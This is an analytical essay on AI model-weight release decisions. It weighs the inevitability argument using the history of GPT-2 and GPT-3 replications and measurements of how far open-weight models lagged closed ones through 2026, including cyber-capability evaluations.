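### Profit, values and shared errors

The unilateralist's curse model assumes that everyone is trying to promote the common good, which companies aren't always doing. Bostrom and colleagues note that self-interested agents can go wrong either because their interests differ from the common good or because they misjudge their interests. A company that publishes to win customers may already have an accurate view of the harm, in which case telling it to correct its estimate is useless.

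This supports the inevitability argument's forecast that someone else would have released the model. If rivals publish for money, a release can be likely even when everyone can see that the model is harmful, whereas honest error alone would make such a release unlikely. But the first company to publish will tend to be the one with the most to gain or the least concern for the harm, so its willingness to publish is still poor evidence that publishing is good for anyone else.

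People can also disagree about releasing a model because they have different values. In the 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it in 1979. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb, but thought it more important to end the secrecy that kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. The magazine and the governments could have agreed on every fact and still disagreed about publishing. Some supporters of open weights similarly care more about preventing a few companies from controlling AI than about the misuse of a particular model. They may be outliers without having misestimated anything, so the argument that the most optimistic estimate is probably too high doesn't apply to them. Their critics then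 have to argue about values directly, or that a small minority shouldn't impose an irreversible choice on everyone, whatever its values.

The errors may not be independent either. AI developers read the same papers, use similar tests and hire from each other. If five developers shared all of their errors, they would act like one developer, and the chance of a harmful release with V* = −1 would be 16 per cent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be about 41 per cent, compared with 58 per cent when the errors are independent. Correlation therefore weakens the curse, but it also weakens the evidence from other developers' restraint. If three rivals held back because they had all read the same alarming report, their restraint is closer to one opinion than three. A majority vote also offers less protection, because it can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

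### When one developer can block the rest

The same problem can make a group too cautious. If a project needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic person decides, and good projects fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution that the rest support. The mathematics is the same with the signs reversed, so if a release were worth +1 and each of five developers could veto it, the chance that at least one would wrongly do so is 58 per cent. Someone who holds a veto should therefore discount their pessimism, just as someone who can release a model alone should discount their optimism.

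A norm that nobody may publish a model until every leading developer agrees would give each of them a veto, which OpenAI did not have over GPT-2 because others could build and publish it. The norm would also let companies that profit from closed models block their open competitors and present this as caution. Bostrom and colleagues similarly warned in 2013 that the principle of conformity could help already powerful groups coordinate. Their example was a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would prefer to see fall apart whenever one boss wanted to leave.

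A majority vote prevents any single developer from vetoing a release, but if only the leading developers vote, they could still act as a cartel. Including independent researchers, or people the release would affect, would reduce that danger. It would also slow the vote, and a developer that never agreed to the vote might publish before it ends.

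## How long others took to match GPT-2 and GPT-3

A developer that holds a model back gains at most the time until someone else publishes an equivalent. OpenAI held back the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and the time other developers took to match them gives some idea of how long that delay can be.

### Measuring the wait

Outsiders can observe how long others take to publish the equal of a withheld model, but releasing a model changes what others do next. A release may speed up the next equal release, because rivals can study the model, copy its methods or train on its outputs. It may also delay that release or make it pointless, because a company gains little by spending millions on something people can already download. The time between the two releases can therefore be shorter or longer than the wait would have been if the first developer had held back, and the dates alone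 aren't enough to tell which.

A withheld model gives a cleaner test, but the test is imperfect because withholding also affects rivals. OpenAI published papers on both models, so rivals knew the method worked. Keeping the weights private also gave some researchers a reason to build their own models. In *OPT* (2022), researchers at Meta complained that such models were difficult for outsiders to study without the weights, and offered a model of GPT-3's size to interested researchers. Meta might not have built it if OpenAI had released GPT-3's weights or never mentioned GPT-3. The evidence from GPT-2 and GPT-3 therefore applies to developers that withhold a model's weights but describe the model in public.

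People who say that others "caught up" may also have different dates in mind: when another developer trained an equal model without telling anyone, when it shared the weights with outsiders who applied for them, or when it put them online for anyone to download. The replacement time ends with the public download. A private match supports premise 1, that someone else can build the model, but the inevitability argument also depends on the public download. The match and the download came close together for GPT-2 but more than a year and a half apart for GPT-3.

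### GPT-2: a rough copy after six months

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps. According to Solaiman and colleagues, it published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May (OpenAI first gave the size as 345 million) and one with 774 million in August. It held back the full model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, for nearly nine months until 5 November, when the AI news site Synced (2019) reported its release.

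The students at Brown University published OpenGPT-2, their public copy of GPT-2, in August. This was about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and just after the 774-million-parameter version came out. Anyone could download the weights or generate text on a web page. The training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, as Howard had predicted the day after OpenAI's announcement. Gokaslan and colleagues added that slower methods would have been considerably cheaper.

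It is less certain how closely the copy matched the original. The similar scores the students reported were for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Two models with similar perplexity can still differ in how convincingly they write, and the students did not test that. They also had to collect their own training data, because OpenAI had withheld the original set, and they could not match it exactly because OpenAI had given few details of how it cleaned the text. They tried several times to ask OpenAI about the model and its evaluation, without success.

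The students also had some help from OpenAI, because they prepared their text with an encoding tool it had published alongside the smaller versions of GPT-2. Six months is therefore how long it took when OpenAI was already releasing the model in parts. It might have taken longer if OpenAI had published nothing, though probably not by much for a model this cheap. Nobody can say how long a closer copy would have taken, because there was little reason to make one once the original was public in November.

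Others could have published sooner. OpenAI's August count of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 is probably too low. OpenAI said that conversations with such groups were difficult because they touched on proprietary systems, and that it often wasn't clear whom to ask. In the same month, the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding. Leahy also had a full-size copy, though a weak one, and didn't release it. Most of the groups able to publish a full-size model held back, but a single team with donated computing power was enough for one to appear, as the inevitability argument predicts.

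While OpenAI waited, it looked for signs of misuse on websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, according to Solaiman and colleagues. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, which the researchers attributed to press coverage. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people taking part showed little technical understanding. By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of spam and phishing but no evidence that anyone was writing code for either.

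This is weak evidence about the full model. Until August people could misuse only the smaller versions, and OpenGPT-2 had been public for less than three months when OpenAI reported its findings. The monitoring also covered the people who were easiest to watch. Solaiman and colleagues knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models but could not see what those governments were doing.

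### GPT-3: a match in seven months, a download in 26

The most detailed account of how others caught up with GPT-3 is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study Ben Cottier carried out for the think tank Rethink Priorities, mostly in 2022. He examined GPT-3 and eight similar models. For each, he estimated when the developer finished it, what the computing cost, how many people worked on it and how well it performed. He also recorded what the developer published and why. He spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted about 30 people, 17 of whom had experience developing large language models.

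Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if its developer had trained it to predict text using at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of what GPT-3 needed. Seven of the nine models qualified. His test for replication was stricter. The copy had to have the same architecture as the original and score within 2 per cent of it on the same benchmarks (standard tests of ability).

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. Within seven months DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had a better model called Gopher. Outsiders did not learn of it until DeepMind published a paper in December 2021, and DeepMind never released the weights. Cottier thinks DeepMind could have published about nine months earlier, and that OpenAI had held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months. Both developers seem to have delayed publication partly to slow wide access to a powerful model. Anyone relying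 only on public announcements in early 2021 would have thought that OpenAI was still well ahead.

Meta shared OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. It was the first successful replication of GPT-3 that Cottier knew of, but researchers had to apply for the weights, and he estimated that hundreds to thousands of them could get approval. BLOOM, which anyone could download, was out by July. BigScience, an international group of researchers, had trained it on a French supercomputer with help from Hugging Face and a computing grant from French state agencies.

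| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces the model | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Another developer has an equal or better one | By August 2019 | December 2020 (7 months) |
| Outsiders can get the weights of a rough equal | August 2019 (6 months) | May 2022 (23 months), on request |
| Anyone can download a rough equal | August 2019 (6 months) | July 2022 (26 months) |

The actual gap may be longer than 23 months. OPT-175B scored about 2 per cent below GPT-3 on average across the 14 benchmarks both developers had reported, so it only just met the standard for replication. Readers of the study objected that people who used OPT found it much worse than GPT-3. Cottier replied that if he were starting again, he probably would not count OPT as a successful replication.

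BLOOM was similar to GPT-3 but not a copy of it. In mid-November 2022, nearly 30 months after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90 per cent confident that nobody could immediately download a model uncontroversially better than GPT-3. The closest was GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu. He thought it was probably better, but people had to apply for the weights. The replacement time for GPT-3 is therefore 26 months only if BLOOM was good enough to count as a replacement.

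### The laboratories that could have published

By Cottier's count, other developers had built nine GPT-3-like models before OPT-175B came out, and none had made the weights widely available. DeepMind had Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google had LaMDA-PT and PaLM. Microsoft and NVIDIA had trained Megatron-Turing NLG together. AI21 Labs in Israel had Jurassic-1-Jumbo, and Naver in South Korea had HyperCLOVA. In China, Baidu had ERNIE 3.0 Titan and Inspur had Yuan 1.0.

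Not all nine models were as good as GPT-3. Cottier's definition depended mainly on the amount of computing. He thought LaMDA-PT was probably worse than GPT-3, and he gave HyperCLOVA, a Korean-language model, an even chance of being as powerful. The two Chinese models seemed about as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English. But Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM were clearly better than GPT-3, so at least some of these developers could have published a replacement and chose not to.

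This is the study's most important finding for the inevitability argument. Premise 1 was true of GPT-3 by the end of 2020, within seven months. Premise 2, that another developer would choose to publish, was not true until 2022. Suppose a developer with an equivalent model had argued at the end of 2021 that somebody was bound to publish within weeks because half a dozen others already had one. Those rivals did have the capability, but publication was still several months away and came from a developer outside that group.

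Their reasons for withholding their models were mixed. AI21 Labs sold access to its model, so releasing it would have meant giving away its product. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI all based their decisions partly on concern about misuse. A former Google engineer told Cottier that ethical concerns were the main reason Google had not released LaMDA, and that her managers were sincerely worried about such models "falling into the wrong hands". The study can't separate concern about misuse from commercial interest, since a company with both motives would have behaved the same way as a company with only one.

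Supporters of the argument can point out that Meta, BigScience and EleutherAI all presented their models as a response to a few companies keeping large models to themselves. Cottier expected such reactions to continue for at least five years, because researchers without access would stay frustrated and some richer organisation would take their side. If he is right, withholding models for a long time creates demand for someone to release one, which makes it much safer to predict that someone will publish eventually than that someone will publish soon.

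### EleutherAI and the six-month estimate

EleutherAI had defended its plan to publish a model like GPT-3 partly by citing OpenAI's estimate of a six-month lead at best. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records a similar guess from participants, who suggested that developers might have six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. DeepMind had already trained Gopher when the report appeared in February 2021.

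The forecast of six months was close for the first well-funded rival, but the public waited about four times that long for an equivalent model. The forecast was accurate enough for EleutherAI's argument, which was only that well-funded actors could not be stopped. Anyone who quoted it to show that publishing GPT-3's weights in 2020 would have changed little would have been badly mistaken, at least about people who could not train their own model.

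EleutherAI's attempt took longer than it hoped. According to Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, the group formed in July 2020, initially to make a public replication of GPT-3. Leahy told the AI newsletter The Batch, for its article *Language Models Want to Be Free*, that the model could be finished as early as August, presumably of 2021. The group published models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, and then in February 2022 published GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters and was about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

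*GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes its model as the largest dense model of its type with public weights that the group knew of. A dense model uses its whole network to process every word. When given a few examples of a task, the model did better than similarly sized versions of GPT-3 but worse than the full GPT-3. By then, 19 months had passed since the group formed, and Cottier classed the project as an unsuccessful attempt at replication.

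EleutherAI had cited a group of volunteers as proof that almost anyone could build a model like GPT-3, but neither those volunteers nor any similar group had yet built one. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known model of that class from the two years after GPT-3 came from a machine-learning research company with more than $10 million, working either alone or with universities or a government.

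### Why GPT-3 took longer than GPT-2

Cottier gave two reasons why GPT-2 spread faster than GPT-3. The first was that training GPT-3 took roughly a hundred times as much computing. The second was that OpenAI had published smaller versions of GPT-2, but published no weights for GPT-3 and offered it only as a paid service.

The cost of catching up fell quickly, though. These are his estimates, with the range in which he was 90 per cent confident that the true figure lay:

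| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Most of the fall came from better chips. Meta used a newer NVIDIA processor that could be up to six times as efficient as the one OpenAI had used. Developers had also published more of what they knew about training large models, along with free software for doing it. In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that smaller models trained on more text perform better for the money. Cottier estimates that this cut the computing needed to equal GPT-3 by another factor of three, but it came too late for Meta to benefit.

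Money and skill could partly replace each other. A developer with about $2 million for computing would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories, because its budget left little room for mistakes. With $10 million, it could have managed with about four people who had a combined two years' experience of training large models. Most universities had neither the money nor the skill, and nor would a determined fraudster.

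But cost doesn't explain the behaviour of the largest companies. Six million dollars is little to Meta, and Cottier thought that Google had the staff, data and computing power to match GPT-3 by the time OpenAI announced it. Google was slower than DeepMind because it was less interested in making language models bigger. Students could afford to reproduce GPT-2 whatever these companies decided, but the high cost of GPT-3 kept out the volunteers, academics and small firms most eager to publish, and left the decision with companies that mostly had reasons not to.

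Running a model costs far less than developing one, so publishing the weights removes the larger obstacle for everyone else. According to the Rethink Priorities study, BLOOM could generate 150 million English words in a day for about $240 of computing, although setting it up might take a capable computer-science graduate three months. Generating as much text as 1 per cent of a year's Twitter posts would cost about $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in wages. A propagandist with that budget could not have paid the $6 million that Meta spent to catch up with GPT-3, or hired Meta's engineers. The 26 months did delay such people, although they could have paid for OpenAI's service in the meantime and tried to avoid being noticed.

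### If OpenAI had not published the papers

EleutherAI thought almost all the damage from GPT-3 was done when the paper appeared. Cottier's best guess is that, without that paper and OpenAI's earlier paper on scaling laws, another developer would have either discovered the laws or built a model with GPT-3's abilities about six months later. His 90 per cent range is one to 18 months.

At the lower end of that range, secrecy would have gained almost nothing, while at the upper end, OpenAI brought the discovery forward by a year and a half. Cottier thought the papers might have been published earlier than they needed to be to beat rivals, but lacked the evidence to be confident.

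Cottier also estimated how far ahead of expectations GPT-3 was. If developers' use of computing had followed its average trend, a model like GPT-3 would have appeared in June 2022, 25 months after the real one. A version of the trend that allowed for unusually large projects gave July 2020, a delay of two months. A researcher who had trained large language models suggested that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories towards models like it about a year early. Cottier weighted these three estimates at 30, 50 and 20 per cent respectively, which gives an average delay of 11 months. Different weights could have produced almost any delay between two months and two years.

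Keeping the papers secret would have delayed the leading laboratories, rather than the academics and small firms who were waiting for the weights. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers and the computing power. According to Cottier, they lacked the knowledge that scaling up would work so well, which they got from the GPT-3 paper. They then built better models and kept the weights private. Academics and small firms read the same paper but couldn't afford to act on it. The paper therefore sped up the competition between the leading laboratories, which some people consider the greater danger, but it did not give the public an open model.

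Cottier made similar estimates for other things a developer can publish. If open code for training this kind of model had existed, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner (between one and six), and Meta would have finished OPT-175B about two weeks sooner (between one and six). Meta would have gained less because it had more engineers to write the code. A lack of ready-made training data delayed EleutherAI by about another month. OpenAI did publish GPT-3's settings, such as how fast the model should learn at each stage, and EleutherAI copied them because it could not afford to search for its own. Cottier thinks knowing such settings saves about 8 per cent of the computing needed for a replication (between 1 and 20 per cent).

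Each of these savings is small compared with 23 months, but they add up, and developers who withhold their weights contribute to them. NVIDIA never released the weights of its 8.3-billion-parameter model, but it published the code, which encourages people to train models on its chips. Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on that code. Meta also trained OPT partly on text that EleutherAI had collected. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which each published tool or dataset makes the next model easier to build, until someone can replicate the model that its developer withheld. If a company publishes everything except the weights and then argues that someone else will release a similar model anyway, it has helped bring that release closer.

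### Two models and one analyst

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are the same kind of model from the same developer, but the wait for a public equivalent was four times as long for GPT-3. Cost and the lack of smaller versions may explain the difference, but two cases are too few to check either explanation.

Many of Cottier's figures could be wrong by a factor of several, and he says that many of his conclusions come from reasoning and intuition more than hard evidence. He stopped most of his research in August 2022. His manager reviewed the whole study, and about 14 people working on AI governance commented on the summaries, but none of them repeated the estimates. The dates are more reliable than the counterfactuals, since DeepMind recorded when it finished Gopher and anyone can look up when Meta released OPT. The estimate of six months without the papers is Cottier's own careful guess.

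He also counted only models that their developers had announced. He thought it plausible that a government had secretly trained a model equal to GPT-3, though he knew of no case. If one had, seven months would overstate how long others took to gain the capability. The 26 months would not change, because a secret model is not available to download.

GPT-3 may also have been unusually hard to copy. One reader pointed out that small developers had matched DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, much faster. Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, may have cost about a thirty-sixth as much to train as GPT-3, because it needed about a sixth of the computing and ran on chips about six times as efficient. He guessed that if the language models he studied were a poor guide to other kinds of AI, his probabilities for the broader claims would shift by about 20 percentage points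 on average.

Later research partly supports his emphasis on computing. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that progress at the frontier comes mainly from more computing, and that some efficiency gains stay within the company that makes them, so capabilities may spread more slowly than people often assume. But expensive computing delays a public release only while the developers who can afford it keep their weights private, as nearly all of them did in 2020 and 2021. A rich company that routinely published its best models could have shortened the wait for a public equivalent of GPT-3 to little more than the time it needed to train one.

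## How quickly open releases have followed closed models since 2022

Several rich companies have since regularly released strong open models, first Meta and then a group of Chinese developers. An open model now usually matches a closed language model within months. The exact lag depends on what counts as a match and whether the count starts from the closed model or the open one.

### From DALL-E 2 to Claude Fable 5.1

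OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and the London start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion that August. People who call the two models equal are judging by their pictures rather than by scores on a shared test.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, kept its lead for much longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and finds that no open model matched GPT-4 until Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release.

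A different method gives a much shorter lag for the same Llama model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored as high and the release of the open model's weights. It uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because the index keeps one scale over time. On that index, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind.

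Both figures can be right. Counting back 71 days from Llama's release gives 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o, a newer and better model than GPT-4. The public waited 16 months for an open model as good as GPT-4, and the one it got had nearly caught up with the frontier. (Raschka's chart also begins in May 2024, so it might not show an earlier equal.) For a developer deciding in March 2023 whether to publish a model as good as GPT-4, the relevant figure was 16 months. Counting back from an open model's release measures only the wait for the highest level it reached, even if it passed several levels at once.

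DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but says it did not fully catch up. OpenAI released the finished o1 in December 2024, and if R1 equalled that version, the gap was under seven weeks.

The intervals for 2026 are similar or shorter. Zhipu (now called Z.ai) published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that the model equalled GPT-5.4, then 3.4 months old, on Artificial Analysis's main Intelligence Index. But *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, then six months old. In November Moonshot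 AI, another Chinese developer, published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka finds level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier.

| Closed model | First open-weight match | Interval | Measure of the match | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (April 2022) | Stable Diffusion (August 2022) | 4 to 5 months | Impressions of the pictures | No shared score |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 16 months | Accuracy on WeirdML | On Raschka's index, Llama trailed a newer closed model by only 71 days |
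| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 days | Progress Index | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*: R1 did not fully catch up |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months | Intelligence Index | CAISI: GLM-5.2 was level with the older GPT-5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days | Progress Index | Raschka: developers may have reached such scores earlier in private |

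### Current estimates of the lag

Comparing selected pairs of models can mislead, so several organisations use many models to track how far open-weight releases lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, measures the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged three months, or about 7 points on the index, since January 2023. In May 2026 it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026.

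Scores for individual models are rough. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored higher. But Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6. The average lag across many models is more reliable, but its rise from three months to four is too small to show that closed models are pulling away.

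A lag in hacking ability matters more for misuse than a lag in general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models.

In one comparison, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the other, the models had to carry out long attacks on simulated networks without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never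 been at the frontier in hacking.

AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open models released from January to September 2025. It gives less weight to the network attack tests because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls in these tests lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of a long plan.

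CAISI found a longer lag for V4 Pro. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and assumes that the chance of model i solving task j is

σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On this basis CAISI placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times as high.

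Later estimates fall in the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its index of hacking ability, was six to seven months behind. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relays Hugging Face's estimate of two to five months, based on a ranking that combines several benchmarks.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about eleven months, but Epoch's averages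 show no sign that it is closing. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief, Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

### Why the gap can be wider in use

GLM-5.2 shows how much the choice of test matters, because so many people have compared it with closed models.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
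|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's own account of its coding ability | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months at most |
| Intelligence Index, in yaroslavvb's comparison | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall estimate | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

Part of the difference comes from tests that have become too easy. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored between 95 and 99 per cent on CAISI's three mathematics contests, which is too close to the maximum to show which model is better. On PortBench, a CAISI test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, compared with 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5. A claim like the R Street Institute's, that GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of the leading American models, can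 therefore be true of some tests and very wrong about others.

PortBench is also private, so developers can't train on it. They may train on public benchmarks, deliberately or because the questions have spread online, and they can choose which results to publish. V4 Pro was level with models about two months old by DeepSeek's own figures, but eight months behind by CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index so developers could not train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

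A high benchmark score may also not mean that a model is useful for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for anything economically valuable, despite the stir its release caused. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, from the summer of 2026, can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. If they are right, the public waited much longer than R1's 130 days for a useful open model.

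Many people who can download an open model can't run it. The files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up in Mozilla's report uses 64 or more specialised processors. Tom's Hardware notes that the four-month figure applies to models running on a provider's machines. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. People can rent a hosted copy instead, but they then depend on a company that can see what the model is doing.

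AISI probably underrates the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. A weaker model can also make up for some failures if it is cheap enough to run many times. At list prices, one run of AISI's long network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so someone could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus.

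An open model can also be dangerous even if it is months behind closed ones. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. A closed model could have done the same in the spring, but that makes little difference to the people exposed to those attacks.

### How many developers published at each level

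An average lag doesn't show how many developers are ready to publish. The same four-month lag could come from one company willing to publish or from ten competing ones, and the inevitability argument is much stronger if there are ten.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, scored about 147 on Epoch's index. By a rough count, four developers had published open-weight models at that level by the end of the year. Those models scored between 144.6 and 146.5, which is close enough to call equal given the uncertainty.

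| Developer | Model | Weights published | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | – |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 104 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 25 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | 21 |

If Alibaba had withheld its model in July, the public might have waited until November for Moonshot's. If Moonshot had also withheld its model, DeepSeek's would have arrived less than four weeks later. The argument was therefore much stronger for the third developer to reach this level than for the first. That November, CAISI described a growing number of Chinese companies at the open-weight frontier.

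Fewer developers publish open models at higher levels of capability. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model when it came out in June 2026. Kimi K3 followed about six weeks later, in July, and beat GLM-5.2 at hacking in joint tests by AISI and CAISI, according to the AI news site The Decoder. By December at least two developers, Moonshot and Amazon, had published models as good as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Those two models came out within four weeks of each other, according to Raschka's figures. But only Moonshot had published a model as good as Claude Fable 5.1. A developer whose model would set a new open record can point to few or no other developers that have shown they would publish one as good.

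The developers in the table are separate companies, but all four are Chinese. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports Mozilla's finding that the strongest open models are overwhelmingly Chinese, with the French developer Mistral some way behind. If each of the four had a one-in-five chance of ceasing to publish next year, and they decided independently, the chance that all four would stop would be 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. If a single order from Beijing would stop them all, and that order had a one-in-five chance, the chance of losing all four would also be one in five. Beijing appears to be considering such limits, as R Street reported, so the second calculation may be more accurate.

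### What happened after DeepSeek published R1

The developers who followed also learned from each other. DeepSeek, for example, published both the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and an account of how it had trained the model.

Alibaba published QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, in early March 2025, about six weeks after R1, and said that it performed comparably. Epoch's scores are firmer evidence than the company's own claim, but they set a longer upper limit on the gap. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, released in July, scored 145.8, above the 142.2 of an improved version of R1 that DeepSeek had published in May. Another developer had therefore clearly passed R1 within about six months of its first release, and the improved version within 58 days.

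Withholding R1 could have delayed open reasoning models by more than six weeks, or even more than six months, because its release probably helped others to catch up. DeepSeek's paper described how it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The problems included mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check. A rival that read the paper knew that this worked and could skip many failed experiments. DeepSeek also allowed others to train on R1's outputs and published smaller models made in this way, some of them built on Alibaba's Qwen models.

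Alibaba didn't depend entirely on this help. It had published an early version of QwQ in November 2024, two months before R1, and would probably have produced a good reasoning model anyway. How much R1 sped this up is unknown. Cottier's best guess was that the GPT-3 paper brought the next discovery forward by about six months. If R1's paper saved rivals even a third of that, or two months, the wait without it would have been more than twice the six weeks that Alibaba's claim implies.

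Other followers have started from released weights, as the families of models built on Meta's LLaMA did in 2023. 凤凰网, citing Hugging Face's figures, reports that developers had made more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen models by the end of November 2026. Most of these are adaptations rather than rivals to the frontier. Still, today's lag is measured in a world where weights and methods are already public, and a general return to secrecy would probably lengthen it.

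### Models that nobody outside can use

Developers of open models have also learned from closed models by training on their outputs, which they got through services that sell access. If a developer withholds a model entirely, others can't do this, so the usual lag may be a poor guide to how long they would take to release a comparable one.

Claude Mythos, which Anthropic restricted to a few organisations, is the best recent example. In tests CAISI published in July 2026, the preview version achieved 57 per cent of the goals in ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. GLM-5.2 achieved 21 per cent. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

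The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. That would make sense if distillation mostly copies the answers closed models give, since the public versions of American models often refuse to help with attacks. But GPT-5.5 was on public sale and scored 41 per cent, also well above GLM-5.2, so limited access can't be the whole explanation. Both closed models were recent, and developers of open models may just have needed more time.

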